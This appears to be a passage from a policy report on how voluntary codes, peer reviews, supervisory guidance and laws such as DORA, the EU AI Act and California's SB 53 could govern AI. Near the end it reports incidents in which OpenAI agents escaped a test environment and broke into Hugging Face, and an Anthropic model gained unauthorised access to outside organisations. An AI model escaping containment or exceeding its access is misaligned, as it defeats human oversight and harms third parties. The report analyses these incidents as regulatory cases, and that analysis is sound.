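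Kida and Paetzold found that grey-listing cut capital inflows by 7.6% of quarterly GDP, with a margin of error of about three points. An economy that produces $400 billion a year produces about $100 billion a quarter, so it would receive roughly $7.6 billion less in each affected quarter. They counted a quarter as affected if it fell within nine months of the listing, before or after. When they narrowed the window to one quarter on each side, the estimate fell to 4.8%. Full data existed for only 28 listed countries, and quarters around a listing made up 0.7% of the sample, which makes a precise estimate difficult.

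A more recent study for the Inter-American Development Bank, Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), found a much smaller effect. They used a similar method, checked it with a more flexible one, and controlled for shocks that hit every country in the same quarter. Capital inflows fell by about 2.3% of quarterly GDP, less than a third of the IMF paper's estimate. Inflows also dropped suddenly, by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, on the date of the announcement. Banks had known about the country's bad review for months by then, so the sudden drop suggests that some responded to the listing itself. They estimated the total cost over a year at about 1% of GDP. After FATF removed a country from the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows came back.

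| | Measure | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | Foreign liabilities of banks | Down about 15%; close to zero in a fuller sample |
| Kida and Paetzold | All capital inflows | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | All capital inflows | Down about 2.3% of quarterly GDP |

The earlier studies that Lagarda and Verastegui review are just as mixed. Several found no consistent effect, while monthly data from SWIFT, the network through which banks send payment messages, showed that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments. A small effect is quite plausible because large banks also consult many other lists and buy detailed information on individual customers, so they may learn little from one more list. Listing probably reduces investment in a country somewhat, but the IMF paper's figure looks too high to treat as typical.

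Governments may respond to the list even if being listed costs them little. A finance minister can't know how investors will react, and officials in several countries have cited fear of the list as a reason for reform. This helps explain how FATF could change laws in so many countries while economists still disagree about how much the list harms capital flows.

The evidence is weakest on whether this pressure reduces money laundering itself. Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results concern flows of money and do not show that listing reduces laundering. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, in more than 180 countries. Almost half of the firms that replied did not ask for the proper identification that FATF's standards require. Firms were no more likely to ask for it when the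 email mentioned the international rules. Firms in the United States and other rich countries were less careful than firms in the tax havens that those countries had long criticised.

Listing also harms people who have not laundered money, such as exporters whose bank loses its account in New York. Poorer countries are hurt most. Lagarda and Verastegui estimate that banking inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies, compared with 0.9% in advanced ones.

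### The haze agreement and Singapore's law

ASEAN's treaty on forest-fire smoke is legally binding, unlike the Basel and FATF standards. In dry years, fires on Indonesian farmland, plantations and peat send haze over Singapore and Malaysia. The countries then in ASEAN signed the treaty in 2002, and it took effect the following year. It requires governments to prevent and monitor fires, and to respond promptly when a neighbour affected by smoke asks for information.

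The treaty sets no penalty for a government that fails to do these things. Disputes go to consultation or negotiation, and foreign firefighters may enter a country only with its consent. No outside body grades each government's performance. Indonesia, where most of the smoke begins, did not ratify the treaty until 2014. MAJU, a Singaporean youth policy research group, blames the treaty's failure on weak enforcement and inadequate legal provisions.

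Ratification did not bring an obvious improvement. In 2015, the first full fire season afterwards, fires burned about 2.6 million hectares of Indonesia, according to the government's figures. Koplitz and colleagues (2016), at Harvard and Columbia, estimated that the smoke caused about 100,300 premature deaths in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. The next two severe seasons burned less land, about 1.6 million hectares in 2019 and 1.2 million in 2023. Indonesia tightened its controls on burning and on draining peat after 2015, which may have helped. Weather affects fires so much that these totals can't isolate the effect of the treaty or of Indonesia's own measures.

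The fires of 2026 were the worst on record, according to an Associated Press report (*Singapore and Indonesia set up a task force to combat haze*, ABC News, 2026). Nusantara Atlas, a project that tracks land use by satellite, estimated that almost 900,000 hectares had burned by the end of August, before the usual peak of the season. The report attributes the severity partly to El Niño, a climate pattern that brings hot, dry weather to Indonesia. Singapore had its worst haze since 2015 (*Singapore's worst haze since 2015*, CNA, 2026).

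Singapore stopped relying on the treaty alone in 2014, when it passed the Transboundary Haze Pollution Act. UNEP's *Transboundary Haze Pollution Act 2014* (2014) explains that the Act applies to conduct abroad that contributes to haze in Singapore, and makes companies criminally and civilly liable. Because the main obstacle in such a case is proving who caused the smoke, the Act uses presumptions. If satellite images show a fire on a company's land and the wind was carrying smoke towards Singapore, a court may presume that the company contributed to the haze unless the company proves otherwise.

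The fine was initially capped at S$2 million. In 2015 Singapore served notices on Asia Pulp & Paper (APP), one of the world's largest paper producers, and four smaller companies (Mongabay, *Singapore takes legal action against 5 Indonesian companies over haze*, 2015). It later added a sixth. By April 2016 only two of the six had responded, according to Malay Mail (2016). The land, the witnesses and most of the company records were in Indonesia, where Singapore's investigators had no authority. The Act produced no convictions in its first ten years.

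Singaporean shops acted faster than the courts. In October 2015 the Singapore Environment Council temporarily stopped APP's local distributor from using the council's green label, and the supermarket chain FairPrice took APP's products off its shelves. The government's notices had given the shops a public reason to act. The loss of sales was probably the clearest commercial penalty of the Act's early years, though most plantation companies don't have a well-known consumer brand like APP's.

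Singapore's Parliament amended its haze law on 4 November 2026, raising the maximum fine to S$20 million and adding curbs on companies' business dealings (CNA, *As it happened*, 2026). The government also wanted companies linked to fires to give investigators access to information and premises (Hamzah and Ang, *Govt to propose changes to haze law in Parliament*, 2026). The bill allowed Singapore to block a company's financial services and to act before any smoke arrived (Hamzah and Begum, *Errant firms face $20m fine, blocked financial services under proposed changes*, 2026). Companies would pay for private assessors, and the changes would cover fires from earlier in 2026 (Eco-Business, *Singapore eyes tenfold haze fines, supplier and bank curbs*).

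The new powers rely on Singapore's position as a financial and trading centre, much as FATF's lists rely on New York's. Begum (2026), in *Singapore's stronger haze law could make non-compliant companies 'corporate pariahs'*, reports that experts expect the law to make a difference and that companies may have to audit their supply chains. The law seems likely to make a difference to groups that borrow in Singapore or sell through traders there, but a plantation that borrows from a bank in Jakarta and sells to a local mill has much less to lose.

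Singapore still needs Indonesia's help to gather evidence. The two governments agreed in October 2026 to set up a joint task force, and Singapore offered to share data on companies linked to the fires. Indonesia's foreign minister said more than 50 companies already faced legal proceedings in Indonesia, and ABC News reports that courts had found some of the accused guilty. Those cases were brought under Indonesian law and could have gone ahead without a regional treaty.

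### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The nearest equivalent for AI is a reporting scheme based on a code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023 through its Hiroshima AI Process. In the code, the G7 asks developers of advanced AI to identify and reduce risks, including by testing their systems before and after release. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD opened the scheme in February 2025. Each organisation answers a standard set of questions about its practices, and the OECD publishes the answers.

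| | Legally binding | Who checks | Consequence of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel standards | No | Supervisors from other countries | Possible loss of market access, dearer borrowing |
| FATF recommendations | No | Assessors from other countries | Listing, closer scrutiny by banks |
| ASEAN haze agreement | Yes | No independent reviewer | No penalty in the treaty |
| Hiroshima code | No | No one | None |

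The haze agreement is the only binding text in the table, but FATF puts far more pressure on governments even though no treaty backs its recommendations. ASEAN's digital economy agreement, which takes effect in 2027, will also need more than binding status to influence AI companies.

The first round of Hiroshima reporting produced 25 reports. The OECD then revised the framework. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes the revised version as open to organisations that develop, provide or deploy AI. OECD (2026) presents the May relaunch as a way to help small and medium-sized businesses take part. The second round had produced 35 reports by 19 November 2026.

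OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both rounds. Amazon and SoftBank reported in 2025 but had not reported again. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers reported in neither round, nor did any organisation from an ASEAN country. Of the 35 reports in the second round, ten came from France, eight from Japan, seven from the United States and four from Canada. Many of the organisations are small consultancies or software firms, and one is a preparatory school in South Korea. The framework has spread, but most of the frontier developers missing from the first round were also missing from the second.

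The OECD states that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports before it publishes them, and that taking part does not certify compliance with the code. A buyer can still use the reports to compare what two developers claim, and a journalist or regulator can compare a company's claims with its later conduct. But a developer could describe its testing accurately, release a model that had failed the tests, and remain in good standing with the framework.

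### What a peer review of AI would need

A framework modelled more closely on FATF would review governments as well as companies. Assessors from Malaysia and Singapore might spend two weeks in Jakarta, asking whether any regulator there could inspect a lender's AI system, whether it had ever done so, and what happened after a bad test. They would need a more precise standard than ASEAN's guide. The Lowy Institute's proposal for a regional review mechanism would be a start. Published reviews could be useful even without a FATF-style list, since ministries could learn which of their neighbours' methods worked.

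ASEAN would find it harder to copy FATF's lists. Vietnam and Myanmar are not FATF members, so they have no vote on their own listing, whereas ASEAN's consensus rule would give every member a veto over any list that named it. A group of willing members could publish reviews of one another, but the governments with the weakest rules would probably be the last to join.

Frontier AI also has no obvious counterpart to the New York banks. Companies that sell chips, cloud computing and app distribution could cut off a developer, and a government that controlled them could force them to, but most are American or Chinese, like the frontier developers themselves. ASEAN governments could limit access to their own markets, but the EU's experience with Basel suggests that they would find it very hard to put similar pressure on the United States, where developers make most decisions about which frontier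 models to release.

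## Tests and guidance backed by financial supervisors

A government has more direct power over a company that needs its permission to operate. A bank needs a licence, and the authority that grants it can inspect the bank's records, question its managers and return a year later to check for changes. Financial supervisors publish much guidance that carries no penalty of its own, and banks mostly follow it. In Europe, one such voluntary framework grew into a regional testing programme that is now compulsory for the largest banks.

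### How a supervisor enforces a text without penalties

Supervisory guidance is a set of non-binding expectations that a regulator uses when inspecting the firms it licenses. Suppose the Singaporean lender launches its loan assistant without testing it. An inspector from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, can ask for the test records, and the lender has to explain why it has none. If the explanation is poor, the inspector can report a weakness in the lender's risk management and set a deadline for fixing it.

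A supervisor that is still dissatisfied can use its powers under banking law to demand more capital, restrict new business, remove managers or, in the worst cases, withdraw the bank's licence. MAS says that breaching its guidelines is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but that how well an institution follows them may affect MAS's overall assessment of that institution's risk.

These powers can be expensive for a bank. After the digital services of DBS, Singapore's largest bank, failed in November 2021, MAS made it hold about S$930 million of additional capital. DBS had more outages in 2023, and MAS raised the total to about S$1.6 billion. In November 2023, MAS also barred DBS from acquiring new businesses or making non-essential changes to its IT systems for six months. A bank keeps the extra capital, but has to fund it with shareholders' money instead of deposits. If shareholders'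 money costs six percentage points a year more than deposits, an extra S$1.6 billion of capital costs the bank S$96 million a year. The real cost to DBS was probably lower, since it already held more capital than the minimum.

The freeze on IT changes shows that a supervisor can stop a bank from changing its products. However, MAS acted after failures that customers could see. A loan assistant that rejected creditworthy applicants would cause no outage, so MAS might not find out unless it inspected the lender.

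Inspections don't always get problems fixed either. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 open findings from its supervisors, about three times the average for similar banks. The US Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. The law may also limit what supervisors can do with guidance. In 2021 US banking agencies adopted rules stating that guidance does not have the force of law and that they will not take enforcement action over a breach of it. Banks had complained that examiners were treating guidance as binding, a reasonable objection because doing so can create duties that no legislature has voted on.

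### CBEST and TIBER-EU

The Bank of England launched a testing scheme called CBEST in 2014. Banks already hired hackers to try to break into their computer systems, but these penetration tests often covered a single system, and the bank's security staff might know the date. CBEST testers copied the methods of real criminals and hostile states, attacked the systems that mattered most and kept the exercise secret from the security staff. No statute required banks to take part, but the Bank of England asked the most important firms to do so as part of its supervision.

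The Dutch central bank started a similar scheme in 2016. In May 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming), a common framework for the European Union (EU). TIBER-EU is the closest precedent for a voluntary regional testing framework in AI. The ECB wrote the method, but each country's authorities decided whether to adopt it and which firms to involve.

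Each authority that adopted TIBER-EU wrote a national version, such as TIBER-NL in the Netherlands or TIBER-DE in Germany. The authority could add its own elements but had to keep the core requirements so that authorities elsewhere could accept the results. A bank operating in both countries could then do one test instead of two, which gave it a reason to use the common method. Germany's Bundesbank put its TIBER team in its payments department, separate from banking supervision. Banks may be more candid about their weaknesses with people who do not also set their capital requirements.

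By September 2024, 16 countries had implemented TIBER-EU and financial firms had completed more than 100 tests, according to the ECB's *Adopting TIBER-EU will help fulfil DORA requirements* (2024). If the total was close to 100, that is about six tests per country in just over six years. The programme was therefore for a small number of important firms, and each test took months.

The ECB also reports that the tests delivered concrete results that improved banks' defences. It gives no examples and no comparison with banks that did not take part, partly because banks' weaknesses must be kept secret. The tests quite likely led to repairs that would otherwise have come later or not at all, since defenders who know about a test cannot show how they would respond to a surprise. But the published record does not establish how large the effect was.

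### The steps of a test

The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* describes how the euro area's largest banks now carry out these tests. For example, a bank might want to examine the system that sends its customers' payments.

1. In the scoping stage, the bank selects the functions whose failure would do the most damage, and its management body approves the choice. A small control team inside the bank runs the test and keeps it secret.
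2. An outside firm gathers threat intelligence. It studies who might attack this particular bank and how, and might describe a criminal group that sends employees false job offers to steal their passwords.
3. Red-team testers turn that report into attack scenarios and carry them out on the bank's live systems. The bank's defenders, known as the blue team, do not know that the attack is a test. EU standards require this stage to last at least 12 weeks.
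4. The testers and defenders each write a report, then replay the attack together. They also practise moves that neither side made the first time, which is called purple teaming.
5. The bank writes a remediation plan, which sets out the weaknesses, their causes, the proposed repairs, the people responsible and the deadlines.
6. The authority issues an attestation, which confirms that the test followed the rules. Authorities in other countries can then recognise it.

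A test manager appointed by the authority monitors the process and warns the control team if it departs from the rules. Testers attack live systems, so a mistake could interrupt real payments. As of September 2024, the ECB knew of no noteworthy incident since the framework began.

The secrecy also makes the test harder to game, because the blue team does not know when the attack will come or what form it will take. European carmakers, by contrast, knew exactly how the official emissions test worked. A comparable test of a bank's chatbot would send attacks through the live service without telling the staff who monitor it.

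### Conversion into law

The EU adopted the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in December 2022, and it has applied since 17 January 2025. DORA requires selected financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, the legal name for tests of this kind, at least every three years. It also requires the detailed standards for these tests to be "in accordance with the TIBER-EU framework", and those standards came into force in July 2025.

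| | TIBER-EU as a voluntary framework | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Participation by countries | Each country's authorities decided | All EU countries |
| Firms tested | Firms that the authorities invited or that volunteered | Firms that the authorities select, mainly systemically important ones |
| Frequency | No common interval | At least every three years, unless the authority changes it |
| What testers attack | Critical live systems | Critical live systems |
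| Who attacks | Outside testers | Outside testers for the largest banks; some other firms may use their own staff under conditions |
| Purple teaming | Encouraged | Compulsory |
| Deadlines for each stage | Flexible | Strict |
| Pass mark | None | None |
| Refusal to test | No EU-wide penalty | Breach of EU law |

Most of the method stayed the same when it became law. The ECB describes the core requirements of the two versions as identical, and it changed the framework in early 2025 to keep them in line. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA* (2025) lists the changes, including the stricter deadlines and compulsory purple teaming. The law is looser in one respect, because the old TIBER-EU framework required everyone to use outside testers.

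The main legal change is that a selected bank can no longer decline to be tested. Among the banks that the ECB supervises directly, the standards cover those whose failure could threaten the financial system. The ECB can add others or exempt some, and many small banks remain outside the programme. Extra voluntary tests don't count towards a selected bank's compulsory schedule, which gives it less reason to volunteer.

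TIBER-EU gave legislators a tested method and authorities that already knew how to supervise it. The ECB acknowledges that bank supervisors usually lack the skills to guide such a test, and several national authorities planned to keep their existing teams for the compulsory tests. Even with this head start, the law began to apply almost seven years after the framework was published. The EU might have made testing compulsory without TIBER-EU, but it would have had to invent a method or start with less experienced testers.

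DORA also covers technology companies that supply banks. A bank's contract with a supplier of an important service must require the supplier to cooperate in a test where necessary. EU supervisors can also oversee the most critical suppliers directly. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers for this oversight, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the 19 had developing AI models as its main business.

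### Testing and repair without a pass mark

DORA requires a bank to test and to plan repairs, but it sets no passing score. The attestation certifies only that the test followed the required procedure. A bank could receive one even if the red team took control of its payment system. It could also be refused one for warning its defenders without permission, even if they repelled every attack.

According to the ECB, the test is meant to teach the bank about its strengths and weaknesses as well as to check compliance. If a bank breaks the testing rules and does not correct the problem, the ECB can stop the test and order a new one. If the bank tests properly but leaves a serious weakness unrepaired, the supervisor can act under its general powers, which include raising capital requirements. The remediation plan must also explain the risk of leaving a weakness unrepaired, which implies that banks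 do not have to repair every weakness immediately.

A pass mark would make banks want easier scenarios and weaker testers, because skilled attackers with 12 weeks can usually find some way in. Without one, a bank can hire good testers and learn from them without risking a failed test. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell a well-defended bank from a badly defended one when both have completed the procedure.

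These tests also examine systems that are already in service, so they do not determine whether a bank may launch a product. An AI regulator that copied DORA exactly would find faults after release and require the deployer to plan repairs. To delay or prevent a dangerous release, it would also need a test before launch and the power to act on the result.

### Singapore's AI guidance for banks

MAS has moved more gradually towards supervising banks' use of AI. In 2018 it issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). The principles did not include a method for checking whether a credit model, for example, was unfair, so in 2019 MAS started the Veritas project with a group of financial and technology companies. The group produced methods and open-source software for assessing models against the principles, beginning with fairness in credit scoring and marketing.

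Veritas suited models that predict or classify, but generative AI raised different problems. MAS launched Project MindForge, which published a risk framework for generative AI in November 2023. A second phase ended on 20 March 2026 with a toolkit written by 24 banks, insurers and other companies, according to an MAS release reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026). The toolkit's main handbook contains 17 recommendations, each with suggested practices. Companies that will have to follow the guidance had a large part in writing it, which probably makes it practical but may also make it less demanding.

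In mid-2024 MAS reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of AI models, and that December it published the good practices it had seen. Clifford Chance's *Good Practices for AI Model Risk Management for Singapore Financial Institutions* (2025) notes that MAS meant the practices to apply generally to other financial institutions. The practices included testing models under stress and on different groups of customers, setting performance thresholds, and running simulated attacks. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* also lists monitoring after launch, in case a model or the data it receives changes.

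MAS based a set of guidelines on the review and consulted on them from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. It issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines cover every financial institution in Singapore and all forms of AI, although institutions may adapt what they do to the scale and risk of their AI use. *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions should meet the first group of expectations from 7 October 2027 and the second by 7 October 2028.

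The first group of expectations covers board oversight and the systems for identifying and assessing AI risks. The second covers staff, infrastructure and controls across an AI system's life cycle, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. In the draft, MAS listed testing and the management of other companies' AI among the life cycle controls. Under that arrangement, the expectations most likely to affect what a bank releases will apply last, two years after publication.

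Law firms took the draft seriously even though it was non-binding. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* describes it as a move towards expectations that are ready for supervisors to use, and says MAS is now more likely to examine AI governance in routine inspections. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have an interest in making guidance sound important, but the prediction fits how MAS has handled other technology risks. In 2019, for example, it put key parts of its technology risk guidelines into a legally binding notice on cyber hygiene.

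### Using another company's model

MAS holds the lender accountable for its loan assistant even though a Californian developer built the underlying model. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) confirms that the final guidelines cover AI that other companies develop, operate or provide.

Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore* lists tests from MAS's consultation draft, to be done in the context of the institution's own use and with its own data. The lender would have to try the assistant on real loan files, perhaps including files in Bahasa Indonesia. If the developer disclosed too little about the model, the lender would have to do compensatory testing, meaning extra tests to make up for the missing information. It would also need a plan in case it lost the service, and a contract with clauses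 such as a right to audit the supplier and a right to be told when the supplier introduces AI.

If the developer will not reveal how it tested the model for bias, the lender might run the Starter Kit's bias test itself on 2,000 past applications, changing only the applicant's sex or ethnicity. This could find a bias relevant to the lender's own customers, but it would miss some other weaknesses, such as a rare instruction that makes the model disclose confidential data.

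If the lender does none of this, MAS can respond as it would to any other weakness in risk management. As with DBS, its response would probably depend on what went wrong and how managers reacted.

ASIFMA (2026), the main trade association for financial firms in Asia, with about 150 members, expected the draft to be costly. It warned that a full register of AI uses could discourage banks from adopting more AI. It asked MAS to let algorithms that had been piloted on a small scale go into service before testing was complete, and to allow lighter tests for low-risk uses. It also questioned whether every system could have a "kill switch" to turn it off immediately.

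These requests suggest that banks expected the guidelines to affect the timing of launches. A bank that considered them optional would have little reason to ask for an exception. But the trade association was trying to change the draft, and industries can exaggerate the cost of rules, as European carmakers did. The association also did not oppose the draft's 12-month transition outright, provided MAS supplied templates and checklists. It asked MAS to consider longer or phased deadlines, and the final version has phased deadlines.

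### Pressure on developers

MAS does not supervise the Californian developer, so it can only put pressure on it through its customers. One lender that spends $200,000 a year on the model has little influence. If 100 institutions with similar contracts asked for the same notice of model updates, the developer would have $20 million of annual sales at stake. It might offer all of them a version of the model that does not change, advance warning of updates and a fuller account of its tests. Once it had prepared those documents, it could give them to banks in Malaysia and Indonesia at little extra cost.

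ASIFMA says its members already struggle with frequent, unannounced changes to suppliers' AI products. It wants MAS to focus banks' duty to obtain notice of changes on the general-purpose AI providers they contract with directly. It also argues that suppliers should be accountable for the parts they control and provide certificates or other assurances. A report from one of Singapore's accredited AI testers could become such an assurance, which would make the voluntary toolkits more important.

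But a bank can keep using a secretive developer's model if it compensates with enough testing of its own, and it may prefer that to losing the best model available. The extra testing still makes secretive suppliers more expensive to use, which should give open ones a modest advantage. A developer is unlikely to delay a worldwide release because some banks in Singapore need longer to examine the model. More plausibly, those banks would switch to it a few months later than other customers.

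The guidelines may also influence deployments outside Singapore. Digital Policy Alert indicates that they apply at group level, so a Singaporean bank may have to extend them to subsidiaries in Jakarta or Kuala Lumpur. This could spread Singapore's testing practices through the region without a decision by ASEAN, but only within banking groups that MAS supervises.

These effects are expected but not yet documented. No institution has to meet the guidelines until October 2027, and MAS has not published a case in which the guidelines delayed or stopped a launch. Banks may already be changing their processes to prepare, but that would not show that the guidelines have constrained deployment.

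The 2024 review describes one sign of restraint. According to Mondaq's *Managing artificial intelligence*, a bank let generative AI assist its staff but not deal directly with customers. The bank restricted deployment in this way before the guidelines existed. It may have been worried about its supervisor, but it may equally have been worried that a chatbot would give customers false information. We cannot credit MAS with the decision without knowing what the bank would have done otherwise.

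MAS could produce much better evidence by repeating its 2024 review in 2029, after both groups of expectations apply. It could ask how many AI projects each bank had delayed, narrowed or dropped, and why. It could then compare the change since 2024 with the change at banks in a jurisdiction with weaker guidance. The 2024 review would be a useful baseline, although it covered only selected banks and may overstate how careful smaller institutions are.

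### Beyond banking

TIBER-EU's testing methods would transfer to AI more easily than its enforcement. A hospital could hire red-team testers to attack a medical chatbot, replay the attacks with its staff and write a remediation plan. A licensing ministry could then check whether the hospital had made the repairs. Insurers and telecommunications companies also have regulators that know them well and can return to inspect them.

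Most organisations that deploy AI have no comparable supervisor. An online shop, a recruitment agency or a start-up that makes a companion app may need to register as a business, but no authority regularly examines how it manages risk. A data protection regulator can investigate a complaint, but usually only after the harm has occurred, and it may never deal with the same company again. A bank that misleads its supervisor will face it again the next year with less goodwill, while a small app maker may have closed by then.

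ASEAN's central banks could copy the way TIBER-EU spread by agreeing on a common way to test AI in banks, adopting it one country at a time and accepting one another's results. Indonesia's financial regulator issued AI governance guidance for banks in 2025, and Malaysia's central bank published a discussion paper on AI the same year, so both have earlier work to build on. However, ASEAN would depend on each national supervisor to insist that banks fix the problems the tests found, whereas Europe had the ECB, with direct power over the largest banks, and a legislature that could later make the tests compulsory.

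Developers of frontier models are even harder to supervise in this way, because they have no MAS licence to lose and MAS has no general right to enter their offices or read their test results. Tan reports that in July 2026 MAS and Singapore's banks formed a taskforce to strengthen their defences against technology risks from frontier models. MAS can require a bank to prepare for attacks that use such a model, but it cannot require the developer to withhold the model.

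## How voluntary codes acquire legal force

MAS cannot order a Californian developer to test a model, but California can, and so can the EU, whose market is too large for most developers to leave. California and the EU have both passed laws on frontier models. These laws set few technical requirements of their own and mostly give legal force to codes, standards and company policies that began as voluntary.

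Legislators can accept a code as evidence that a company has met a broader duty, or require a company to follow its published safety policy. They can also shield companies that use a named standard from some penalties. Governments can refuse to buy from suppliers that don't meet a standard, and courts can use a voluntary code to decide whether a company misled the public or was negligent.

### A code as evidence of compliance

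The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. It places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to pose such risk. These developers must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act doesn't specify how many tests are enough or which results are acceptable.

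The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and others, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission and a board of member states have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with this part of the Act, which the Commission enforces through its AI Office.

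Suppose two developers release equally capable models in Europe, and only one has signed the code. The signatory can show the AI Office that it followed the code. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they do so. The other developer must prove that its own methods satisfy the Act. Even then, the Commission suggests that it do so by comparing its measures with those in the code, and warns that it may receive more requests for information.

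Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and France's Mistral among the first signatories. Anthropic signed too. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list.

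Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that "forcing" is too strong. But the underlying duties apply to every developer that sells in Europe, so signing adds much less to a company's burden than it would if the code stood alone.

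### What signatories must do before a release

A developer that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and states which it will accept, then gives the framework to the AI Office. For each new model with systemic risk, it must consider at least four dangers: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It then tests the model and normally brings in independent evaluators. It can skip them if it cannot find anyone qualified or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

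The developer may release the model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable. By the time of release, it should normally have sent the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework not to release a model that can break into a well-defended company network unless safeguards block 99% of requests to do so. Testers find that a new model has this ability and that its safeguards block only 96%. The developer must improve the safeguards and test again, or hold the model back. If it would otherwise have launched the model on schedule, the framework has constrained deployment by delaying it.

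The developer chose the 99% threshold itself, much as companies that use Singapore's Starter Kit set their own, but a regulator receives the developer's threshold and results and can question both. A developer that set its threshold at 90% to avoid delays would have to defend that figure to officials who had also read its competitors' frameworks.

### European enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. But developers do not need its approval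 to launch.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, and describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

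Two incidents that summer gave the Office its first difficult cases. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. On 11 September a spokesman for the Commission said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

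The AI Office then questioned both companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. It had judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Both companies had signed the code, so signing did not exempt them from investigation. The change from voluntary disclosure to a formal request matters because the Commission can fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information.

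It is unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape during testing, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. OpenAI's agents ran on experimental versions, which favours the companies. But the Act also requires developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which Commission guidance counts from the start of the main training run. If the companies' reading prevails, the code's safety chapter will have legal backing when a model goes on sale but much less during earlier experiments.

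By early December the European Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the cases could open that month or be delayed until January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not announced a fine, restriction or recall.

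Staffing may limit what the Commission can do. When the new powers took effect, its model evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A team of that size can read reports and investigate a few incidents, but it would struggle to repeat every developer's tests before each release. Any restriction the Commission imposed would apply only in the EU. A lender in Singapore could keep using a model that the Commission had withdrawn in Europe, unless the developer chose to withdraw it everywhere.

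### A duty to follow one's own safety policy

California instead required frontier developers to publish safety policies, which they had already been doing voluntarily, but did not prescribe the policies' thresholds. The law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models exceed a threshold of computing power. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also follow the framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

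OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. But the final law lets the state accept a federal substitute only for incident reporting.

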